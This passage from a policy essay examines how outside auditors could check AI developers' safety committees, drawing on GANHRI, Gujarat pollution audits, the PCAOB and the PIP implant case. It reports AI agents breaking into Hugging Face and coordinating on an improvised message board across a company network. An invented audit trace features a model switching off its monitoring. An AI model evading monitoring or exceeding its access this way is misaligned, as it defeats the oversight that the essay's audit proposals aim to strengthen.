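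Within about six months the commission had a team preparing amendments to its founding law and had written a guideline on choosing members. In October the Sub-Committee on Accreditation (2014) deferred the grade again, because the guideline was not binding and would let each of the three appointing authorities write its own procedure. It deferred the grade a third time in March 2015. The Sub-Committee on Accreditation (2015) noted that by then the commission had proposed a second set of amendments, and that the ruling and opposition parties had both openly invited nominations.

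In May 2016 the Sub-Committee on Accreditation (2016) recommended A status. The amended law set eligibility criteria, let civil society groups recommend candidates and required the appointing authorities to choose members transparently. It also protected members from liability for official acts done in good faith. But the law did not require the authorities to advertise vacancies or to use a single independent selection committee.

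The accreditation process probably caused much of this. The criticism was largely the same in 2008 and 2014, but the commission acted only when its grade was at risk, and the new law closely followed the Sub-Committee's list. Pressure from other UN bodies is a rival explanation. A UN Human Rights Council document records that the UN's Human Rights Committee, a separate body of experts, recommended a law on transparent selection in late 2015. The commission had proposed its second set of amendments months earlier, so the recommendation may have helped the law pass but cannot explain its drafting. One country's experience cannot show how often deferral works.

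The reform did not change who chooses the members. GANHRI (2021) found that the three appointing authorities still had no single, consistent process. President Yoon Suk Yeol appointed Ahn Chang-ho to chair the commission in September 2024 and declared martial law that December. In February 2025 the commission urged the courts to protect Yoon's right to a defence and rejected a proposal to investigate whether martial law had violated citizens' rights.

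By then 204 civic groups had asked GANHRI for a special review (The Korea Times, 2025), and GANHRI scheduled one for that October. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination linked "serious problems" in the commission's functioning to the missing selection committee. In December 2026 the commission apologised for its recommendation and for "undermining our independence" (The Korea Times, *Rights commission apologizes for recommendation on Yoon's right to defense*, 2026).

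So a commission with an A grade and improved rules later said it had failed at its main job. A single selection committee might have chosen different members, but nobody can know. The commission's members disagreed about whether it had failed. Six voted for the apology and four against, and Ahn, who abstained, maintained that the recommendation was a call for due process. An auditor who judges performance will often face disputes like this one.

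### What existing standards ask of internal oversight

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, requires top management to assign responsibilities for AI and to review the management system at planned intervals. The organisation must also run impartial internal audits and measure whether its system works. Outside certifiers interview staff and sample records as well as reading policies. But the organisation largely sets the objectives it measures itself against. The standard does not require a committee independent of management, or give anyone the power to stop a release. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. About a year later it weakened its own pledge to pause development, which the standard did not prevent.

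The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer. Developers can sign the chapter to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its eighth commitment, signatories assign four jobs for managing severe risks: overseeing risk management, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and checking that the arrangement works. The oversight job can go to a board committee or an independent body. Signatories also promise to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

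A developer can satisfy much of this with an organisation chart. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary. This identifies who is responsible, but an auditor would also want to know when those directors last received test results before a release, and whether they could have delayed it. The promise of adequate resources allows an auditor to ask about performance, but the Code does not specify what level of resources is adequate.

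Internal auditing offers a better model. A company's internal audit unit checks the company's controls and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors' global standards require the unit to undergo an outside assessment at least every five years. Assessors typically interview directors and executives, read a sample of finished audits and grade how well the unit conforms to the standards. They examine the quality of the unit's work as well as its mandate and its access to the board.

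This process has weaknesses too. The unit can assess itself and have an outsider validate the result, and the company pays the assessor. But the institute bars two companies from assessing each other, which two AI safety committees might otherwise be tempted to do. A version for AI would sample release decisions instead of finished audits.

### Why the developer cannot write the standard

Developers know their models best, which is an argument for letting them write the rules. California's SB 53 takes roughly this approach. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law relies on frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. This makes sense for technical choices, such as which test best detects a model's ability to design a pathogen. But a developer that writes its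 own obligations can also relax them when they become expensive.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version built around published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

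Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This is a serious argument, and the risk reports may give outsiders more to examine than the old policy did. But Anthropic's board could amend the policy without any outsider's consent. If Anthropic had continued training a model without adequate safeguards while a competitor was close behind, an auditor checking the company against its own policy would have recorded a failure in January and might have recorded none in March.

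OpenAI kept its old document and added another. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code, alongside its *Preparedness Framework* of 2025. Not For Private Gain calls the new text a "watered-down version" and lists what it leaves out:

- In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability in certain fields. The new framework contains no such commitment.
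- The older text provides for outside evaluations and tests of safeguards, whereas in the newer one OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from experts.
- The Safety Advisory Group loses its explicit responsibility for determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.
- The older text covers models that OpenAI uses internally. The newer one covers them only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight.

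OpenAI says the two documents serve different purposes. When it announced the new framework, the company described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework applies the relevant parts to particular legal duties. On that account, OpenAI has withdrawn nothing. A company that faced penalties for breaking every voluntary promise might also make fewer of them.

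The critics still have a point about enforcement. OpenAI designates the newer framework as the one that counts under SB 53, so it can be penalized for breaking that framework, but it can apparently break the stronger promises in another document without penalty. The newer framework also leaves gaps that matter to an auditor. It rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable but does not specify who decides what is acceptable, and it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on deployment decisions.

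OpenAI's procedure for changing the new framework is fairly open. Its legal department oversees updates, and the company publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It also presents them to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but it is unclear from that wording whether the committee can reject a change. The public may learn of a change only after it has been made.

A sensible division of work would let developers propose technical tests while an outside body writes the criteria for the oversight body and controls changes to them. Writing those criteria requires little secret knowledge. For example, checking whether a committee received a report before a release date only requires knowing the two dates. Developers could comment on drafts and ask for amendments, but a looser rule would apply only after the outside body approved it. Brundage and colleagues similarly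 argue that auditors should be able to set their own criteria instead of merely validating the company's chosen approach.

### Detailed rules or broad principles

The outside author still has to decide how detailed to make the standard. A specific rule might require that the committee receive test results at least ten working days before it votes. Anyone can check that, but a developer could comply by sending 4,000 pages on the last permitted day. A broader principle might require that members receive results in time to influence the decision. That addresses the problem of sending 4,000 pages so late, but the developer and the auditor may argue about how much time is enough.

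GANHRI has run into both problems. In 2014 the Sub-Committee raised concerns about the Korean commission's cooperation with civil society. The commission replied with a detailed report that counted more than 160 instances of cooperation in a year, and the Sub-Committee accepted this as sufficient. Such a count is weak evidence that the commission listened to the groups involved.

GANHRI also publishes General Observations, which give more specific guidance on its broad principles. One of them warns that placing an institution's offices too close to the government's can deter complainants. A regional network of human rights institutions cited this warning in opposing a plan to move the Korean commission to the country's administrative capital, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Asia-Pacific forum urges Lee to rethink moving human rights commission to Sejong*. The guidance gives critics something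 definite to cite, but someone still has to judge whether the offices are too close.

Detailed rules do not always produce more consistent verdicts. In the 1990s John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing home inspections in the United States, which had more than 500 specific standards, with those in Australia, which had 31 broad ones. The Australian ratings were more reliable. American inspectors had far too many standards to check properly, so different inspectors concentrated on different ones. Australian inspectors could discuss each standard with staff and residents until they agreed on a rating. Nursing homes are much easier to observe than AI developers, so the result may not carry over fully, but it weakens the assumption that ratings based on judgement must be arbitrary.

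A standard for safety committees could combine the principle that members must receive results in time to influence the decision with a minimum of ten working days, which a developer could miss only if it justified an emergency. The auditor could still fail a developer that met the deadline but buried the important result in thousands of pages. The auditor would have to give written reasons, and the developer could correct factual errors before publication. The outside body would also need to review the ten-day minimum regularly, because developers may learn to work around it and it may not suit the next generation of models.

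## Accrediting the auditors and keeping them independent

An auditor who fails a developer may lose it as a client. In most industries, the company under audit chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire another firm the next year. AI developers also control their evaluators' access to unreleased models and internal records, which gives them extra leverage. Even without a bribe, an auditor who hopes for more work can skip a test that might embarrass the company, or describe a serious fault as something to improve.

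### When honesty pays

An auditor that weighs only money will report a fault when

r × S > q × V

where r is the chance that someone rechecks the audit and catches a false report, S is what the auditor then loses, q is the chance that an honest report costs it the client, and V is the value of the client's future business. Suppose a client will bring in $2 million in future fees and has an even chance of leaving after a bad report. Honesty then costs the auditor $1 million on average. If rechecks catch one false report in ten, the auditor must stand to lose more than $10 million before honesty pays. A small audit firm may not have $10 million to lose, so catching more false reports would probably work better than threatening a bigger penalty.

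| Remedy | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Assignment by a third party** | The developer can no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it (lowers q) | The developer may get an auditor who knows its systems less well, and companies will lobby whoever does the assigning |
| **Payment from a pool** | The fee stays the same whatever the auditor finds (lowers q) | Someone has to collect the money and set the fees, and a fee that is too low buys a poor audit |
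| **Rotation** | The auditor has to leave after a few years anyway (lowers V) | Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems from the beginning |
| **Cooling-off periods** | Staff cannot go straight from auditing a company to a job there, or the reverse (lowers V for individuals) | Many of the best-qualified people have recently worked for a developer |
| **Re-inspection of audits** | A second team repeats some of the work (raises r) | Someone pays for that work twice, and more people see the developer's secrets |
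| **Liability** | People harmed by a bad audit can sue the auditor (raises S) | Small auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems |

Brundage and colleagues recommend versions of several of these, with allowances for how few AI experts there are. For example, a lead auditor should hold no shares in the developer, but a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under someone else's direction. They also want auditors to avoid relying on one client for too much of their revenue. Other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers would break either limit, because it would get an average of 20% of its fees from each.

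Insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy, rather than the developer, could fund the auditors. Brundage and colleagues list these options but do not choose between them, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Anthropic has endorsed paying evaluators from a pool, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In AI, however, a pool would solve only part of the problem, because a developer that no longer paid an evaluator could still refuse it access to the next model.

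### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these remedies work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 it has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends the results to the state regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

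Working with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left 240 under the old one for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
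2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also made surprise checks at some plants under the old system, to see what auditors normally did. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, and that 73% of them were in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely passed 29% of readings.

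Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The difference falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants.

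The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute the small rise to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. Better auditing made enforcement more effective only where the regulator was already willing to punish.

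The researchers put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Over a longer period, auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

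### Which parts would work for AI

A regulator or industry fund could assign auditors to AI developers and pay them a fixed fee, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The fee would have to cover the real cost of the work. The assignments would probably have to last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits, because an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems.

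Rechecking the results of an AI audit would be much harder than it was in Gujarat, where a second team could usually return to the same chimney within two weeks and repeat the measurement. An AI developer may have changed its model by then, and the second team would need the same confidential access as the first. Rechecking could also be very expensive. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate. That would have paid for about 440 audits at the Gujarat rate.

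A second auditor can easily recheck some evidence about AI developers, such as the date when a safety committee received its test results. The auditor can also rerun an automated test if the developer has kept an exact copy of the model. Finding out whether the committee would really have delayed a release takes longer, because the auditor has to interview the members again, and they have already had practice answering.

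There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. If an accreditor rechecked 20% of five audits, it would check only one. The other four developers' auditors would go unchecked, and everyone would soon know which ones. Rechecking a random part of every audit would work better.

### How the United States audits its auditors

Large American accounting firms used to review one another's work through a programme run by their professional association, which had the same weakness as peer review among human rights institutions. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report around the time Enron, one of Andersen's biggest clients, collapsed. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron had been paying Andersen roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it disputed the accounts.

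In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this system for auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC supervises the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation, and appoints its five members, only two of whom may be or have been certified accountants. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so it does not depend on the firms it inspects.

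A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years, although China kept its inspectors out for a long time. The inspectors select audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The PCAOB publishes the faults they find without naming the client. Any criticism of the firm's quality controls stays confidential if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

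The PCAOB can fine a firm, bar individual accountants or cancel the firm's registration, which ends its work for listed companies. The firm can appeal to the SEC. The largest fine so far was $25 million, which KPMG's Dutch firm paid in 2024 after hundreds of its staff cheated on training tests.

Many audits are still poor. In 2023 PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had failed to collect enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined, and in 39% the following year. These rates probably overstate the problem, because the inspectors tend to choose risky audits. Firms have also tried to game the inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB employees hired by KPMG's American firm helped it obtain confidential lists of planned inspections. The firm then revised some of the working papers, and the SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. An AI accreditor would need to keep its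 inspection plans secret and stop its staff from moving straight to the firms they inspect.

The PCAOB also left the basic conflict of interest in place, because companies still pay their own auditors, even though the audit committee chooses them. Sarbanes-Oxley made the partner in charge of an audit rotate every five years but let the firm stay indefinitely. In 2011 the PCAOB considered making firms rotate too, but dropped the idea after strong opposition from business. The European Union requires firms to rotate, usually after ten years. The PCAOB's own survival is uncertain. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept the measure out of the final law.

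### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

Europe relied more on private certifiers for medical devices, and on the courts when the certifiers failed. A breast implant manufacturer had to choose and pay a "notified body", a private company that a government had approved to check manufacturers. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors did not test an implant or read the purchase records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel. French health officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women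 had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

Women who had received the implants sued TÜV Rheinland, which replied that PIP had deceived it too and that the law had not required it to test the implants. In 2017 the European Court of Justice largely agreed about the law, ruling that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although it had to investigate once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages.

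National courts reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one woman's claim in 2017, but in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients and sent another case back to a lower court. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. The country's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light.

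Liability imposed so late and so unpredictably gives certifiers only a weak reason to inspect more carefully. A specific rule would have been more useful, and the EU has since required notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. It also tightened the requirements for becoming a notified body. So few companies qualified at first that in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for recertifying older devices. Strict accreditation for AI could lead to a similar shortage of auditors.

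### An "auditor of auditors" for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose starting with an accreditation programme that evaluators could set up themselves. The basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity or information security. Organisations would earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality controls. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work, so academics could join audits while they trained.

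The second proposal, a body modelled on the PCAOB, would need governments to create it. The body would set standards for auditors, check their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and having it repeat the work. Several governments would share the power to appoint and remove the board, so that no single government controlled the body. Many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. This would make the body more trustworthy but slower to create, since the governments would have to agree on it.

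Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such audits or want to, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They would benefit if audits became compulsory, but they would also have to submit to the inspections they propose.

An AI evaluator that lost a voluntary accreditation could go on working for any developer that still wanted it. The accreditor would have no way to enforce its rules unless a government, insurer or large customer refused reports from unaccredited evaluators. The PCAOB can threaten to cancel an audit firm's registration because the law requires listed companies to have an audit and forbids unregistered firms to do it. California has begun to put accreditation into law through SB 813, which calls its state-designated auditors independent verification organisations (IVOs).

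Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditors could face lawsuits out of proportion to their fees, including from developers whose share price falls after a critical report. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue. The PIP case suggests that such protection would be hard to draft. TÜV Rheinland could argue that it had followed the rules, so protection that only required auditors to follow weak rules would have covered it.

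### Who pays today's AI evaluators

OpenAI gave METR the $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face investigation. METR used them mainly to have OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol read the messages of about 1,200 agents, some of which ran on a version of the same model. As TNW points out, OpenAI was the subject of the investigation, its funder and the supplier of its main tool. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than $400,000, which is what an outside customer would have paid.

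METR does not accept payment for assessing risks from frontier AI, but it accepts access and free credits from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt much more than one audit. The credits can be worth large sums. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker stole one of its access keys and spent about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. METR failed to notice partly because it was used to running evaluations on that scale. Evaluators also hold developers' secrets, so an accreditor would need to check their security as well as their independence.

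Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She did not name the evaluators, and her account does not show that anyone has softened a report. But evaluators have a clear reason to be careful, and outsiders would find it very hard to detect excessive caution.

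METR's report on the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, drew similar complaints from readers. One commented that OpenAI could stop the free credits, limit future access or invite nobody next time. Another replied that OpenAI had let the investigators come back twice when the planned two days proved too short. METR disclosed the free credits. OpenAI could also redact the report, but METR states in the opening, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text points out.

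The evaluators' best defence is that refusing such terms would have left the public with only OpenAI's account of the attack. Voluntary access may also be more useful than access required by law. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to prompt deeper changes.

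Few other organisations could do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that dedicated frontier AI evaluators employed only a few hundred people. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The same evaluators therefore keep returning to the same developers. METR published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September and a review of part of Anthropic's risk report in October, and OpenAI admitted METR as one of its four assessors in November. If developers had been required to change evaluators every year, they would soon have run out of qualified ones.

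Government institutes are one alternative. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and did not need money from developers, but it depended on them for early access to models, and its budget depends on ministers. Large accounting firms have the staff and the audit experience, but they would have to hire AI specialists and give up consulting work for any developer they audited. The shortage could soon get worse. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that an expert panel in California has recommended compulsory testing by independent auditors.

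More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September suggesting that developers admit several evaluation groups at once and give each the same access as the developer's own safety staff. This would make it harder for one timid evaluator to hide a problem. A payment pool could also hold computing credits. If developers had to contribute credits and a neutral body distributed them, OpenAI could no longer punish METR for a critical report by cutting off its credits. OpenAI could still refuse METR access unless a contract or law guaranteed it.

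## Getting evidence when the company withholds it

Even a well-paid, independent auditor with a clear standard depends on the developer for documents. The committee's minutes, the papers its members read and the related emails belong to the company, and managers may prefer to withhold them.

### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor of an oversight body needs six things:

- **Minutes**, with the date of each decision and the reasons for it. The auditor can compare them with members' calendars to find meetings that nobody minuted.
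- **The papers put to the committee**, including earlier drafts, in case somebody removed a warning before members saw it.
- **Incident logs**, in which staff number and date each fault when they find it. A missing number may mean that someone deleted an entry. METR was still urging developers to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically in the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, so an auditor cannot assume that a full log exists.
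- **A record of overruled advice**, with the name of the person who recommended a delay, the name of the person who decided against it, and the reason.
- **Private interviews** with committee members and the staff who write for them, with no manager or company lawyer in the room.
- **The freedom to trace one decision** from the first warning to the outcome. The auditor has to choose the decision, because a company that chooses will offer its best one.

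The following trace is invented. It concerns a developer whose committee has a good charter and meets before every release.

| Date | Event | Where the auditor finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A tester finds that a new model switched off its monitoring software in 4 of 200 runs | Incident log |
| 5 March | Her team leader recommends a two-week delay | Email to the internal safety group |
| 9 March | The head of product sets the release for 24 March | Launch plan |
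| 12 March | The safety group supports the delay, and the head of research overrules it | Record of overruled advice |
| 16 March | The committee receives a 90-page paper. The four runs are on page 61, and the recommended delay is missing | Final paper, and a draft of 13 March that includes the recommendation |
| 18 March | The committee approves the release | Minutes: "Safety results discussed. No objections." |
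| 24 March | The company releases the model | Release log |
| 2 April | A customer reports that the model switched off its monitoring | Incident log |

The launch plan shows that the head of product set the release date a week before members received anything, and the draft shows that somebody took out the recommendation. An auditor who had only the minutes and the final paper would find little wrong, because members received the results eight days before the release and approved it. In interviews, the auditor can ask the paper's author who wanted the recommendation removed, and ask each member whether seeing it would have changed their vote.

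If the company withheld only the draft, the auditor could still tell from the email and the final paper that members never read the recommendation, but not whether someone had cut it or the author had forgotten to include it.

An auditor could trace one of OpenAI's decisions in this way. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board to move around the company's network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An auditor would want to know who else heard about the alert and when.

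### Four levels of assurance

An auditor must also decide how far to trust the documents the company does hand over. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much dishonesty the auditor can detect.

| Level | What the auditor assumes about the company | Typical access | Length and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Its statements are mostly true | Tests of one system from outside, an organisation chart, written statements, a few interviews | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
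| **AAL-2, moderate** | It may be careless or selective, but it is not actively deceiving the auditor | Deeper system access, decision records, past incidents, interviews in several departments | Several months; $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3, high** | It may conceal things, but it has not compromised the auditor's monitoring | All models, any decision or process, all relevant staff, continuing access to internal messages about safety | Several years; several million dollars a year |
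| **AAL-4, very high** | It may be trying hard to cheat, with ample resources | All of AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit is too shallow for judging an oversight body. The auditor can read the committee's charter and ask who reports to whom, but Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit at this level cannot detect a gap between the documents and what people actually do. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which the auditor reads decision records and compares them with interviews. Their sample conclusions for AAL-2 include "the release gate was followed for this deployment", a finding that a customer or regulator could use. An AAL-2 auditor could still miss the invented case above if they sampled a different release.

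Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible because the auditor would have to rule out models that the company never mentioned. That requires compute accounting, or tracking the company's use of computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues describe this as technically challenging. For AAL-3, they also want computer records that carry cryptographic proof of their origin. AAL-4 adds hardware that can prove what it has been running, and auditors would destroy some chips to look for tampering.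 AAL-3 is also hard to organise because it needs several accredited auditors working for years, with money that does not come from the developer.

However, much of what an AAL-3 auditor would need to examine a committee requires only the developer's consent, not new technology. A developer could let an auditor read any meeting minutes, interview any employee and watch release decisions as they happened. Managers could still hide a model from the committee, and the auditor might not find it either. But the audit would catch the missing recommendation in the invented case, which is probably a more common kind of failure than a secret training run.

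### Five answers to a refusal

A restriction on what an auditor may see or test is called a scope limitation if it weakens or prevents a conclusion. The auditor can respond in five ways, starting with the mildest:

1. **Record the limitation.** The auditor lists in the report what the company withheld and the reason it gave.
2. **Qualify the conclusion.** The auditor might find that the committee met the standard, except that nobody could check whether members received the March results in time.
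3. **Decline to give a conclusion.** If the company withholds all the minutes, the auditor has no basis for a verdict and explains this instead.
4. **Report to the regulator.** The auditor tells a public authority what is missing.
5. **Resign publicly.** The auditor leaves and explains why.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite two accounting standards, ISA 705 and AS 3105, as precedents. Those standards are milder. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, but does not conclude that the accounts are wrong. A safety standard could go further by putting the burden of proof on the developer. For example, if it required developers to show that their committees received test results in time, a developer that withheld the dates would fail that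 requirement.

In American accounting, each of the auditor's stronger responses has consequences for the company. The SEC does not accept annual accounts if the auditor has declined to give an opinion on them or has given one qualified for lack of evidence, and a company without acceptable accounts can eventually lose its stock exchange listing. If an auditor reports to the board that the company has left a serious illegal act uncorrected, the board has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board fails to do so, the auditor must send the report to the SEC. When an auditor resigns, the company has four business days to announce it and must disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor.

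AI auditors have almost none of this support. They can record a limitation, qualify a conclusion or decline to give one, provided their contract lets them report a developer's refusals to provide evidence, as Transluce's does. These steps help readers decide how far to trust a report, but they have little effect on the developer unless a customer, insurer or regulator rejects incomplete audits. Declining to give a conclusion puts pressure on a developer only if the developer needs one by a certain date.

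Reporting to a regulator works only if the regulator can force the company to hand over evidence. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the EU, a third of the members of the AI Act's scientific panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, according to TNW.

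Resignation can backfire for a voluntary auditor. The developer might get a few days of bad publicity and then find a more agreeable evaluator, and the public would lose an outsider who was willing to object. The threat to resign would be stronger if the developer could not release its next model until another accredited auditor had taken over.

### How American inspectors got access to Chinese audits

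For years the PCAOB had no effective response to China's refusal to give it full access to audits. By 2022 it was inspecting firms in more than 50 jurisdictions (China Briefing, *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*). But Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) describes a stand-off of more than a decade over Chinese firms, during which American investors relied on audits that the PCAOB could not properly check. The Chinese authorities cited state secrets laws, among other arguments (DLA Piper, 2022).

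The SEC first pressured the audit firms. In 2012 it brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for withholding papers from its investigators. A judge ruled in 2014 that four of them should be barred from auditing US-listed companies for six months, but they settled the following year for $500,000 each. The firms risked punishment in China if they handed over papers without permission from the Chinese government, which had little to lose from the case.

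In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented roughly $300 million of sales. Congress later passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020. It required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022) puts the number of Chinese companies at risk at around 200, including Alibaba.

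In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, so the first bans could have come in 2024. China signed an agreement on access on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB then tested it by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. PCAOB (2022) lists three conditions that it treated as complete access:

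- Its staff alone chose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities or giving advance notice.
- They could read the complete working papers, with nothing blacked out, and keep the information they needed.
- They could interview and take testimony from everyone who had worked on the audits.

On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB announced that China had met all three conditions, which reset the three-year clock. The sample included large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries, to which China had previously refused access. Two weeks later Congress shortened the period before a ban from three years to two, so Chinese companies would lose their listings sooner if China refused access again.

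In May 2023 the PCAOB reported that its inspectors had found serious gaps in the evidence for all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC audits they inspected. It described the early findings as typical of a first inspection in a new country. In November 2023 it fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to training tests.

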